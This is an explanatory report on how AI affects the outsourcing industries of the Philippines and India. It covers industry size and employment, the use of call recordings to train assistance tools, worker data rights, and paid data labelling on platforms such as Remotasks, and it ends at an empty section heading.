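# AI and the Outsourcing Economies of the Philippines and India

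## How the Philippines and India came to depend on outsourced work

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means hiring an outside firm, often in another country, to run tasks such as customer support, payroll or claims processing. India and the Philippines are the two largest suppliers of these services to foreign companies, and India also sells software services on a much bigger scale. Together the two countries' industries employ nearly eight million people. Most of their income comes from work that people do by phone or computer, and AI systems can now do many of those tasks.

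The Philippine industry calls itself IT-BPM, short for information technology and business process management. The term covers contact centres (offices that handle customers by phone, chat or email), back-office work, IT services and smaller fields such as animation. In India, BPM means only the customer-service and back-office part of a wider technology industry. A multinational can also move work abroad without using a supplier, by opening a global capability centre (GCC), an office it owns and staffs itself. For example, a foreign bank that has its own employees in Manila keep its accounts has offshored the work but not outsourced it.

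### Why clients moved the work

Companies outsourced work to the Philippines and India mainly because wages there were lower. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025) cites an estimate that offshoring cut clients' costs by 20 to 40%, even after the expense of setting up abroad. It dates the Philippine industry to 1992.

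Wages had long been lower in Asia, but distance kept most service work at home until the 1990s, when international phone and data links became cheap enough to carry a customer's call or a client's files to another continent. *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (U, Agner and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Asian Productivity Organization, notes that service industries had been sheltered from foreign competition because services were difficult or impossible to trade without such technology.

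Language and schooling then influenced which work went to each country. The United States ruled the Philippines until 1946 and left behind schools that taught in English. In *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), the country's trade body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, still advertises a "neutral tone" and cultural closeness to America. According to the Japanese policy brief *さらなるサービス高度化を狙うフィリピン IT-BPM 産業の成長戦略* (柏原, 2026), the industry began by attracting call-centre companies and finding staff for them, and later added fields such as health information management.

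India came to depend on outsourced work through software engineering. Firms such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys first sent programmers to clients' offices abroad, then used satellite links to do the same work from Bengaluru and other Indian cities. The rush to repair old code before the year 2000 brought them many Western customers. In *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, Mukund Jha, who runs an app-building company, recalled that software was slow and expensive to build, so companies sent the work to India, where it cost less.

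The time difference helped because a programmer or claims processor in India can finish work while the American client sleeps. Call-centre workers have to be awake when their customers are, so they work through the night. CNA's reporters met one in greater Manila whose day was beginning at 10pm, and another in Bengaluru who works from 8pm to 5am.

In the Philippines, outsourcing also provided jobs for graduates who would have had more options in a country with a larger manufacturing base. U and colleagues describe an economy that moved from farming to services without fully industrializing. Industry's share of GDP fell from 35% in 2000 to 28.2% in 2023, while the share of services rose from 51.1% to 62.4%.

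### How large the two industries are

The Philippine industry earned $40.3 billion in 2025 and employed 1.89 million people, according to IBPAP. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) estimated that the previous year's revenue of $38 billion equaled 8.2% of GDP and that the industry accounted for about 64% of services exports. Only remittances from Filipinos abroad bring in more foreign exchange. The industry employs a fairly small share of the country's workers, at 3.8%.

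The industry's revenue overstates its contribution to GDP, because revenue includes money that firms pass on to landlords, power companies and software vendors, whereas GDP counts only the value that an industry adds. In the government's survey of the sector, the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023), expenses other than pay came to about 42% of revenue. If that proportion held across the whole industry in 2024, the industry's direct contribution to GDP would be closer to 5%. Cucio and Hennig also give two different ratios of revenue to GDP for 2023, 7.4% and 8.1%.

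AMRO attributes 83% of the industry's 2024 revenue and 89% of its employment to contact centres, and sees this concentration as a vulnerability to automation. But the category is broader than its name suggests. The contact-centre association's figure for 2025 is 1.68 million workers, again about 89% of the total (Newsbytes.PH, 2026). IBPAP gives the same figure for "contact center and business process services", which also covers accounting, human resources and content moderation. The government survey uses finer categories, and in 2021 customer relationship management, telemarketing and other voice work made up 76% of the jobs it counted. About three-quarters is therefore a safer estimate than nine-tenths for the share of workers who deal with customers, although it comes from an older and narrower count.

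Most of the clients are American. IBPAP says that North America accounts for 65 to 70% of buyers, and in the 2021 survey, 64% of the sector's foreign revenue came from the United States. But the survey classed only 37% of all revenue as foreign, strangely low for an export industry, so its country shares cover only part of the business.

India's industry is several times larger than that of the Philippines. According to the Indian trade association Nasscom's annual review, *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), revenue reached an estimated $315 billion in FY26, the financial year ending in March 2026, including $246 billion from exports. IT services brought in $149 billion, engineering and research work $63 billion, and BPM $59 billion; software products and hardware supplied the rest. India's BPM segment alone earns more than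 the entire Philippine industry. The Philippines leads in customer service by phone, chat and email combined, and IBPAP ranks it first in delivering "customer experience" and healthcare services.

The Indian industry employed 5.95 million people in FY26, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, which draws on the same review. The industry is usually said to make up about 7% of GDP, a figure the Daily Tribune (2025) dates to fiscal 2024. That percentage is approximate, because Nasscom has since raised its FY25 revenue estimate from $283 billion to $297 billion, a correction almost as large as the following year's growth. The United States is the largest foreign market for India's industry too. Nasscom's release does not break down exports by country, but it reports that Asia-Pacific and the Middle East led export growth.

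Dividing revenue by headcount gives roughly $53,000 per worker in India, including hardware sales, and $21,000 in the Philippines. The mix of work probably explains much of the gap. Within the Philippines, IBPAP puts revenue per worker at $20,100 in contact centres and business processes and $33,300 in IT services.

### Why the counts disagree

Articles on the Philippine industry put its workforce at either about 849,000 or about 1.9 million. The smaller number comes from the government survey, which found 849,058 workers in 2021. Nearshore Americas' *The Big AI Pivot* presents that number as current, along with a count of firms and an average salary that also match the 2021 survey.

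The age of the government figure explains less than half of the gap. For 2021, IBPAP reported 1.44 million workers, about 590,000 more than the government found. The remaining 450,000 or so are jobs that the association says the industry has added since. U and colleagues attribute the difference within a single year to coverage. The government survey covers only formal-sector establishments in a fixed list of industry classes, while the association may draw on a different sample of firms. An insurer's in-house centre, for instance, could fall outside the official list if it is registered under insurance.

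The figures also differ on growth. The Manila Times (2025) reported that the next government survey, for 2022, showed employment up by just 0.7% and the number of companies down by 7.3%. IBPAP's figures for the same year show a rise of more than 8%. Nearly all of the more recent numbers come from the association, which exists to promote the industry, so they warrant caution. Its categories also overlap. Adding its separate totals for contact centres, IT, healthcare, GCCs, animation and games would count healthcare and GCC staff twice and give about 2.4 million workers.

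The figure of roughly 6 million for India is Nasscom's count of 5.95 million, and The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom* specifies that these are direct employees. Totals of 7.5 to 8 million, and even 15 million, also circulate. These have to include people Nasscom leaves out, such as contract staff, or workers elsewhere whose jobs depend on the industry's spending. The choice of base affects how severe a forecast looks, since a loss of two million jobs would be a third of 6 million but only about 13% of 15 million.

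### What the wages pay for

In 2021 the average IT-BPM employee in the Philippine survey earned 440,411 pesos, which U and colleagues calculate was 39% more than the formal-sector average. Unlike the millions of Filipinos who work overseas, these employees can earn from foreign clients without leaving their families. Paul Ponce, the night-shift worker CNA met in Manila, said the job had put four children through private school and allowed the family to buy a house.

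Other people also depend on outsourcing workers' pay. Nearly all the customers of one eatery near Manila are back-office workers, and its manager, Michelle Payuan, told CNA that even a partial cut in call-centre staff would hurt. Many of the eatery's employees come from other provinces and send money home, so call-centre layoffs in the capital can also reduce the income of households far away. In Bengaluru, property broker Manjesh Rao said that IT and BPO workers make up the major share of home buyers, especially first-time buyers.

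The industry's own spending adds to this. The businesses from which Philippine IT-BPM firms buy most include real estate, employment services, retail trade, electricity and banking, according to U and colleagues. AMRO reports that 71% of the 427 economic zones registered with the country's main investment-zone authority in 2024 were IT parks and centres. Companies have also taken jobs to cities outside the capital, where property costs less and graduates are easier to recruit. One site in Davao, in the south, grew from fewer than 100 call-centre workers to about 1,500 in the year to November 2016.

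The effect of losing outsourcing income on the rest of the economy is harder to estimate. U and colleagues cite an output multiplier of 6.7 from the official input-output tables for 2018, which means each peso the industry spends is supposed to generate 6.7 pesos across the economy. That looks too high. The same tables give the sector a backward linkage of 0.79, and on the usual scale a value below 1 means an industry draws less on its suppliers than average. In its development plan, the government expects one million new direct jobs by 2028 to bring another 1.1 million indirect ones. That ratio of about one job elsewhere for each outsourcing job is more believable, though it is a projection and has not been observed.

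### Tasks, jobs and the demand for labour

Workers in these industries help developers and employers build and improve AI systems through their recorded calls, their corrections and the data they label. Those systems then compete for the workers' tasks. Ivan Peregrina was a quality analyst in the Philippines who reviewed recorded calls and scored how call-centre workers handled them. When Peregrina's employer introduced an AI tool to do the scoring, human analysts had to check its output because it still made many errors. The tool later replaced Peregrina and more than 70 colleagues, Peregrina told CNA. Recordings from one call centre can also train a product that takes over work at another.

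A system can take over a task without taking over the whole job. A call-centre worker looks up accounts, explains bills, calms angry callers, decides on refunds and writes up notes. The economist JC Punongbayan makes this distinction between tasks and jobs in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), in which an AI system helps with a conversation but a person is still responsible for solving the problem. If software writes the notes, the worker has time for another call. Whether the employer still needs as many workers depends on how many calls there are to take.

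Cucio and Hennig summarise the standard economic account of how machines affect labour. Machines displace workers from some tasks, make the remaining workers more productive, and create new tasks, such as maintaining the machines. At a contact centre, the first two effects reduce the number of workers needed for a given amount of work, but cheaper service may lead clients to buy more of it. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which relates the change in the quantity bought to the change in price.

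An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong the response has to be. Suppose that a centre employs 100 workers. It installs an AI agent, software that handles a customer's request by itself, and the agent resolves 30% of contacts. The workers take the other 70%, and an assistance tool, which suggests replies while they talk, raises the number they resolve per hour by 15%. Only this last figure has a basis in research: it is the average gain in a 2025 study of customer-support staff that Punongbayan cites. The centre now needs

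70 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 61 workers

for the same volume of contacts. To keep all 100 in work, volume must rise by a factor of 100 ÷ 61, or about 64%.

Labour per contact has fallen by 39%, so the centre must handle 64% more contacts to keep its total labour unchanged. If it lowers its price by the full 39%, an elasticity of 1 is just enough, because clients spend the same total as before and buy 64% more contacts. If the price falls by only half as much, to 80.5% of its old level, clients have to respond far more strongly. With a constant elasticity *e*, volume grows by a factor of (1 ÷ 0.805)^*e*, which reaches 1.64 only when *e* is about 2.3.

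The second case is closer to the accounts of real firms. Pay made up 51% of IT-BPM companies' expenses in the 2021 government survey, so a 39% saving on labour would cut total costs by about 20%, before the cost of AI. Even a supplier that passed on the whole saving could not cut its prices enough for an elasticity of 1 to be sufficient.

Some of the example's assumptions understate employment, and others overstate it. AI agents tend to get the simple requests, so the remaining contacts should take longer than the old average. If they take 20% longer, the centre needs 73 workers, and volume has to rise by only 37% to keep employment unchanged. However, the 15% gain is an average. Cucio and Hennig note that in an earlier version of this research, novices gained the most and experienced staff little, so a centre full of beginners would see a larger gain and need fewer people. The example also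 leaves out new tasks and holds the share of contacts that AI resolves at 30%, though better systems would raise it.

Growth on this scale would have to come from companies that have never outsourced, or from existing clients that outsource work they now do in-house, because people do not call their bank more often when the bank pays less per call. Punongbayan thinks lower prices could win Philippine firms both kinds of business, but warns that demand might grow only slightly while AI lets the firms operate with fewer workers.

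Automation also reduces the savings that first drew companies abroad. If each contact takes 39% less labour and the wage gap stays the same, a client saves 39% less per contact by hiring in Manila instead of Ohio. According to Nearshore Americas, an analyst at the research firm BMI has suggested that AI could bring some outsourced work back to rich countries for similar reasons. In that case, lower prices would lead companies to buy more customer service, but not more from the Philippines or India.

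## Call recordings as training data for the tools that automate calls

Call centre supervisors have long used recorded conversations to coach staff and settle disputes, and callers grew used to notices about quality monitoring. The recordings also show how people solve customers' problems, in more detail than a manual does. Outsourcing firms and their clients already had years of such material when language models became good enough to learn from it.

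### From a recorded call to a trained model

Before a phone call can be used as training data, speech-recognition software transcribes it and separates the customer's words from the worker's. The company also removes card numbers and other details it should not keep. The software makes mistakes, especially on noisy lines, and any that nobody catches end up in the training data. Chats and emails are easier to use because they are already text.

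The company then labels each conversation with how long it took, whether it solved the problem, and how the customer rated it. Its systems usually hold this information already. Without these labels, a model would learn from bad conversations as readily as from good ones.

Developers also single out the best workers. In Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, a draft paper on who owns workplace expertise, the economists report that AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its top performers. The best-documented case comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, the study behind the 15% productivity gain used in the arithmetic above. It concerns an assistance tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool's developer gave extra weight to conversations that top performers had handled. A language model learns by predicting the next word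 and adjusting itself when it is wrong, so the training process tries to reduce a total of the form

total error = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

where *e* is the model's error on one conversation and *w* is that conversation's weight. If a top performer's chat had a weight of 3 and an ordinary chat a weight of 1, a mistake in imitating the top performer would count three times as much. (These weights are only an illustration.)

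GPT-3 had already learned general English from books and web pages. Further training on the company's own conversations, called fine-tuning, taught it about particular products and the problems customers have with them. The developer then trained it again to favour replies that expressed empathy and supplied the right technical document, and to avoid unprofessional language.

Once the tool is running, its users produce more training data by accepting, editing or ignoring each suggestion. The developer also uses the top performers' new conversations to update the model. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This work is close to data labelling, which is a separate paid industry in the Philippines and India.

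Recordings of back-office work can also supply training data. Cullen and colleagues describe software that records an employee's screen while they copy data between forms or file a report, then uses the recording to build a program that repeats the steps.

The same conversations can train an assistance tool or an AI agent. The GPT-3 system showed its suggestions only to the worker, who could discard bad ones. A company that sends replies straight to the customer needs a more reliable model, because no worker checks them first.

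### What the assistance tool did for 5,172 workers

A large American company that sells business software to small firms used the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not name the company. They analysed about 3 million chats handled by 5,172 support workers, some employed by the company and others by outsourcing firms. They report that 80% of the workers, roughly 4,100 people, were in the Philippines. The chats were all typed, so the study does not test whether a tool trained on phone calls works as well. The work was fairly demanding. Sessions averaged about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

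The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each worker had to attend a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and the budget limited how many workers could have access. On average, 5% of a team's members had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it by January 2021. In all, 1,636 workers in the sample received it.

Because colleagues on the same team started at different times, the researchers could compare people who had the tool with people who did not have it yet. They estimated the equation

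*y*ᵢₜ = *δ*ₜ + *α*ᵢ + *β*AIᵢₜ + *γX*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y* is the number of issues that worker *i* resolved per hour in month *t*. The term *δ* accounts for whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, *α* for lasting differences between workers, and *X* for time in the job. AI equals 1 once a worker has access to the tool, so *β* measures the gain from it. The term *ε* is the variation that the equation doesn't explain.

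Managers tended to give the tool to workers who were already faster, so the estimated gain depends heavily on what the researchers adjusted for. Before receiving the tool, these workers resolved 2.0 issues per hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never received it. Adjusting only for month and location gives a gain of 23.9%. When the researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between workers and for experience, the gain fell to 15.2%, or 0.30 extra issues per hour on a base of 1.97. The 2023 working paper estimated about 14%, which is why both that figure and 15.2% circulate.

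The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020, with similar results. The pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would normally be, because the researchers had no data on the control group and had to compare the pilot's users with all other workers without the tool.

Most of the gain came from speed. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

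Gains varied widely around the average. Productivity rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of workers and did not change significantly among the most skilled fifth. People with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year showed no gain. New workers who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 issues per hour after two months, a rate that workers who never had it took eight to ten months to reach.

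For the most skilled workers, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted these workers, or that they may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how the best performers work.

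The strongest evidence that the tool spread the best workers' habits to everyone else is in the wording of the chats. The researchers scored how similar two sets of messages were in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. High- and low-skill workers scored 0.55 against each other without the tool and 0.61 with it. A skilled worker's own messages from before and after the tool's arrival scored 0.67, so the groups closed about half of the distance to that level. Low-skill workers changed their writing more than top performers did, as one would expect if they were picking up the top performers' habits.

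Workers also seem to have learned from the tool. When the system failed, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The effect appeared among people who had followed its suggestions closely and was absent among those who had often ignored them. But failures were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

The evidence suggests that the model passed top performers' skill on to novices, but does not prove it. The researchers caution that a change in customers' problems could also have changed the wording. They also had no model trained without the top performers' chats for comparison. Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-3's general fluency, or from the tool's links to the company's technical documents. Workers in the Philippines also began to write English that read more like a native speaker's, and they improved more in this respect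 than their American colleagues.

The study measures only how the tool assisted people, who handled every chat. The researchers had no data on wages, hiring at the firm or its total demand for labour. They calculate that the company could have dealt with the same number of issues using about 12% fewer hours of work, but they did not observe whether it cut any jobs. The tool was also built on a model from 2020, so its results provide little evidence of how much work today's systems could do alone.

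Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that when a company trains models on its workers' conversations, the workers produce training data as well as solved problems. Top performers supply many of the most useful examples, but they may put less effort into new solutions once suggestions are available. The researchers therefore think that pay policies that reward people for contributing to training "could be important". They are concerned about the quality of future models; they do not argue that the company owed these workers money, and they propose no sum. Wired raised the question of fairness more directly in its coverage of the research, as quoted by MIT News: "Should the top workers whose chats trained the bot be compensated?"

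The company's existing bonuses did not solve this problem. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical worker's pay, and thought the tool might have increased bonuses by helping workers hit their targets. They also warned that companies commonly tighten targets when too many workers reach them. Top performers had the least to gain because the tool barely made them faster.

### The quality analysts who checked the AI's scores

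Ivan Peregrina, the Philippine quality analyst who lost his job to the AI scoring tool he had been checking, supplied the kind of judgement that such a tool has to reproduce. He told CNA, in an article reposted by Hiru News, that the tool replaced more than 70 analysts, including two supervisors. He has since been looking for part-time work to pay for basic needs and his mother's medicine.

A quality analyst can listen to only a small sample of each worker's calls, but software can score all of them. Renso Bajala, secretary-general of the BPO Industry Employees Network, described a system that assesses a worker's words, the pitch of their voice and the solution they offer. Bajala called quality analysts "the first line of workers" that AI is affecting.

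Other tools give workers this kind of feedback while they are still on the call. An employee of the outsourcing firm Concentrix told the news site Rest of World that the company's program indicates when to slow down, speed up or show empathy. Another Philippine worker, Bahala, said the program also grades staff, and that persistently low scores could lead to probation, lost incentives or dismissal. "I just see it as my boss," Bahala said. The workers who spoke to Rest of World still said such tools made them more efficient.

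Peregrina's account is good evidence that people at one site checked an AI tool's work before losing their jobs to it, but weaker evidence that their checks made the tool better. CNA says only that he "may have helped to improve" it. His employer could have used the analysts' corrections to retrain the model, or just to decide when it was accurate enough to use alone. In the second case, the developer might have improved it with data from other clients.

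The employer's records could settle this by showing whether the corrected scores went into a training set, how the error rate changed, and how many analysts the company moved to other jobs. One worker's experience is also not enough to establish how many quality analysts across the Philippines have lost their jobs, or whether new positions have made up for the losses, which are separate questions from the industry's total employment.

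### Who owns a recorded call

One argument for paying workers is that the recordings contain skills they brought to the job. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), a policy essay from the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, says, "Few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them." It rejects the assumption that people deserve nothing when a company uses their skill to build a system that competes with them, though it does not call all AI training theft. The essay recommends legal frameworks that support workers' ownership of their capabilities.

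In *Appropriating Intelligence* (2026), Paul Quintos, a political economist at the University of the Philippines, draws on interviews with workers in Philippine outsourcing firms. He describes AI systems as a way for companies to capture workers' unwritten knowledge and enclose it in proprietary products. In his account, the gains go to firms in richer countries and reinforce existing inequality. Interviews can show how this happens and how workers experience it, but they cannot measure the value transferred.

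Employers and clients can reasonably reply that the client paid for the call and the worker received a wage for it. The client also supplied the product, the customers and usually the instructions, while an AI firm paid for the engineering. Any one worker's contribution is hard to isolate. The 3 million chats in the GPT-3 tool study come to about 580 per worker, and removing one worker's chats from a training set of that size would barely change the model. Many employees accept that wages should entitle an employer to work products, including recordings of how people do their jobs. When Cullen and colleagues asked American workers about this, only about 14% of the control group disagreed.

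This reply is weaker for older recordings. An experienced worker who took a call in 2018 agreed to a wage for helping a customer, when hardly anyone in the industry expected the recording to be used to train software that could replace the worker. Workers hired today could in theory ask for more, but only if they know recordings are used this way and can afford to turn the job down.

Most outsourcing agreements are confidential and their terms vary, but they commonly treat recordings and transcripts as the client's data and allow the supplier to use them only to provide the service. Under such terms, a supplier in Manila would need a bank's permission to train its own product on the bank's calls. Some agreements allow suppliers to use anonymised data to improve their services, which can cover AI training. Workers are not party to these agreements. Their employment contracts usually give the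 employer whatever they produce on the job, and copyright law in the Philippines and India generally does the same for works that employees create as part of their duties, unless the contract provides otherwise.

Data protection law gives workers some control over recordings, but no share of the money made from them. Under the Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012, a recording of an identifiable customer or worker is personal information. The company must tell people why it is collecting the information, and any later use must be compatible with that purpose. A worker could reasonably argue that a notice about quality monitoring does not cover training a commercial product. In 2024 the country's privacy regulator confirmed that the Act applies to personal data that companies use to develop AI.

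But the employer does not always need consent. It can rely on its legitimate interests, and the Act's implementing rules let it override a worker's objection when the processing is necessary or desirable for the employment relationship. The Act also exempts information that a company lawfully collected from residents of other countries and processes in the Philippines, although the company must still keep it secure. Most of the Act may therefore not apply to an American caller's side of the conversation, even though the Act still covers the Filipino worker's side.

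India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has a similar exemption for outsourcing. Most of its duties do not apply when an Indian company processes the data of people outside India under a contract with a foreign client. The Act also allows employers to process staff data without consent "for the purposes of employment". It is unclear whether that phrase covers training a system to do the employee's job. If it does, employers could use the data without consent, and workers would then have no right under the Act to access or erase it, because those rights apply only where the processing rests on consent. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, but most obligations are due to take effect 18 months later, in May 2027. Until then, Indian workers have only older and narrower protections for sensitive data.

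Both privacy laws protect workers' identities but not the skill they want to be paid for. If a company deletes the names and voices from a transcript, these laws may no longer cover it, even though the text still shows how the worker calmed an angry caller and found the fault. American law, which governs many of the clients, offers even less protection. According to Cullen and colleagues, it generally gives employees no explicit rights over data from their work, and state privacy laws often exclude such data.

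### How workers respond when they find out

Cullen and colleagues tested what happens when people learn that their work can train AI. In early 2025 they showed 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos about AI in the workplace. Both described the same AI abilities, but only one explained that AI systems could learn them from recordings of employees. People who saw that version were less willing to document their work, demonstrate it on camera or accept more monitoring. An index of their reluctance to share knowledge was 35% higher than among those who saw the other video. They were also more likely to expect to slow down or avoid monitored systems, though this difference could have been due to chance.

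People may not do what they say they would, so the economists also tested a real choice. All the participants earned money by answering online surveys, and AI can imitate survey answers too. In a 2026 version of the experiment, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the economists offered 971 people a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

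These were Americans recruited online, and in the 2025 survey 72% of them managed someone. A call-centre worker in Manila or Bengaluru has less freedom to hold back. The company records whole conversations, and a worker who deliberately handles them badly risks a low score and a smaller bonus. Such workers can more easily withhold extra effort, for example by accepting a mediocre suggestion when they know a better answer. Top performers in the GPT-3 study followed the tool's suggestions more often over time, even though their quality slipped, but nothing in the data indicates that they were protecting their jobs.

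Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why workers would hold back. In its simplest form, a worker's future wage is

wage = *γ* × (*θ* − *α*)

where *θ* is what the worker produces, *α* is what the firm could produce with AI if the worker left, and *γ* is the worker's share of the difference. (If *α* is larger than *θ*, the wage is zero.) Suppose that *θ* is 10 and *γ* is one half. Without AI, the wage is 5. If the firm trains a system that can produce 6 in the worker's place, the wage drops to 2, even though the worker is as productive as before. A worker who expects this has a reason to reveal less today, which lowers current output and produces a worse AI system. Under some conditions the firm ends up worse off as well.

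About 70% of the workers who had seen the explanation liked the idea of owning and selling their individual data. In the model, individual ownership can leave them worse off. If colleagues' recordings are close substitutes, a worker gains nothing by refusing to sell, because the firm can build the same system from everyone else's. In the example, the AI system is still worth 6, so the worker's wage and data payment together come to only 2. If the workers own the data jointly and bargain as a group, the firm has no system if they refuse, so they can secure at least the original 5, plus a share of the gains if AI raises output.

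The model does not account for disagreements within the group, and it is also harder to apply to offshore work. If a union at one Manila site refused to license its members' calls, the client might still have recordings of people in Bengaluru or Ohio answering the same questions. In 2023 Hollywood's actors won contract terms that stop studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. But a studio that wants a particular actor's face has to deal with that actor, while a software company can learn how to explain a payroll form from thousands of people.

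## Paid data labelling in the Philippines and India

AI developers pay data labellers to tag, rate, write or correct the material from which a system learns, whereas call-centre workers produce training data as a by-product of helping customers. Much of the labelling work goes to the Philippines and India, sometimes to the same outsourcing firms that run call centres. Some people in the industry see labelling as a source of new jobs while AI takes away old ones. In ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida*, a report on labelling firms near Delhi, the software entrepreneur Arvind Jha called labelling the largest category of jobs that AI has created so far.

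### What labellers do

A self-driving car's model learns to recognise pedestrians from images in which people have marked them. The labeller draws a box around each pedestrian and picks a label from a list. In a video, the labeller has to keep the box on the object from frame to frame. One worker in Noida, outside Delhi, spent eight-hour shifts drawing boxes around a drone as it picked up a parcel, flew off and dropped it. Some of this work pays very little. A labeller identified in the South China Morning Post as Delmar could expect about 50 US cents for a batch of 179 images, which took roughly an hour.

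Robot makers need recordings of physical tasks, a newer kind of data. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026), a New York Times story, describes a test kitchen at Objectways, a labelling firm in Karur, southern India. A worker there used robotic pincers to pick up plates and pour water while cameras recorded the movements for others to analyse. Freelancers supply more footage by strapping phones to their heads and filming themselves chopping vegetables or making beds. They earn $2.50 for each hour of usable video.

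Chatbots need people who read and write well. A labeller may see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the labellers' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so careless choices by labellers can make the product worse. Labellers also rewrite poor answers for the chatbot to imitate, much as the assistance tool in the GPT-3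 study imitated top performers' chats.

Developers rarely hire these workers themselves. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, describes two main routes. Developers can use a digital labour platform, where freelancers usually earn a fee for each task, or a BPO firm that assigns its own staff. Either way, the work tends to continue after the model is trained, because people check its output and the developer needs new labels when its performance declines or it is used in a new setting.

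### Remotasks in the Philippines

The best-documented Philippine case is Remotasks, a platform owned by the San Francisco company Scale AI. Tan and Cabato (2023) investigated it for The Washington Post in *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in 'digital sweatshops'*. Filipinos had started using the platform by 2017, and in 2019 Scale set up a Philippine company, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, to run it. Sign-ups surged when the pandemic sent people home. The company recruited heavily in Mindanao, a southern region where decades of unrest had left few jobs. In the city of Cagayan de Oro it used at least seven sites, including a narrow five-storey building where some 900 people worked in shifts. Others worked from home or in internet cafés. Former employees said at least 10,000 Filipinos did this work.

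The work could pay well at first. Workers recalled earning as much as $200 a week, when six days at the minimum wage paid $36 to $60. Rates plunged in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. A former staff member said that on some projects the fee for a task fell from $10 to less than one cent. The owner of an outsourcing firm that had worked with Scale's Philippine company blamed a "race to the bottom", with people in several countries now competing for the same tasks. The timing fits that explanation, though the tasks may also have become smaller or easier.

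Many workers did not receive even the lower rates in full. Of the 36 current and former freelancers whom Tan and Cabato interviewed, 34 said Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay. One spent four hours on a task that should have earned $2 and received 30 cents. Another was owed more than $150 when the platform closed the account. Several layers of reviewers checked each piece of work before teams in the United States evaluated it. If it was rejected, the worker might have to redo it, accept as little as 2% of the fee, or get nothing. The interviewees were not a random sample, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. But the reporters also gained access to the platform's internal messages, where supervisors often posted notices of late or missing payments.

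Scale said delays were "exceedingly rare" and that specialists reviewed pay disputes. It described the work as flexible by design and said on its website that it was proud to pay a living wage. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who rate platforms on labour standards, gave Remotasks 1 out of 10 that year, which was low even compared with other platforms. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Oxford's Fairwork project surveyed over 700 workers and found that none of 15 platforms did better than the "bare minimum".

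Philippine officials told Tan and Cabato that they were alarmed by the findings but unsure how to regulate the platform. The Department of Information and Communications Technology did not know what workers on such platforms earned. Its head, Ivan John Uy, called data annotation an "informal sector" with no rules to protect workers. Officials also worried about stifling a new industry.

Scale now uses Remotasks mainly for images and driving data, and a second platform, Outlier, for chatbot work. In March 2024 it cut off Remotasks workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to a Rest of World investigation that Gold summarised for Computerworld. In June 2025 Meta, which competes with Scale's other big customers, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and became its largest shareholder. Scale's founder left to join Meta. OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale, as Metz reported in *OpenAI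 is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), and Google reportedly cut ties, according to AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*, a newsletter on data workers.

Filipinos continued to work for Scale after the 2023 investigation, and the complaints continued. The Dutch research group SOMO cites a 2025 report by the labour news site Equal Times, in which Filipinos labelling data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale said they earned less than the legal minimum and had no health insurance. GIZ still listed Remotasks among the industry's platforms in 2026. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market where a seller offered "verified" Outlier accounts based in the Philippines, which suggests that people elsewhere want them. It is not clear how many Filipinos still work for Scale, or what happened to those in the Cagayan de Oro offices.

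The legal position may change. The International Labour Organization has adopted the first binding treaty on platform work, and in July 2026 the Philippines was considering how to implement it, according to Manila Observatory's *Resilient Platform Work PH Launches Report on Philippine Platform Labor* (2026).

### Where the figure of two million comes from

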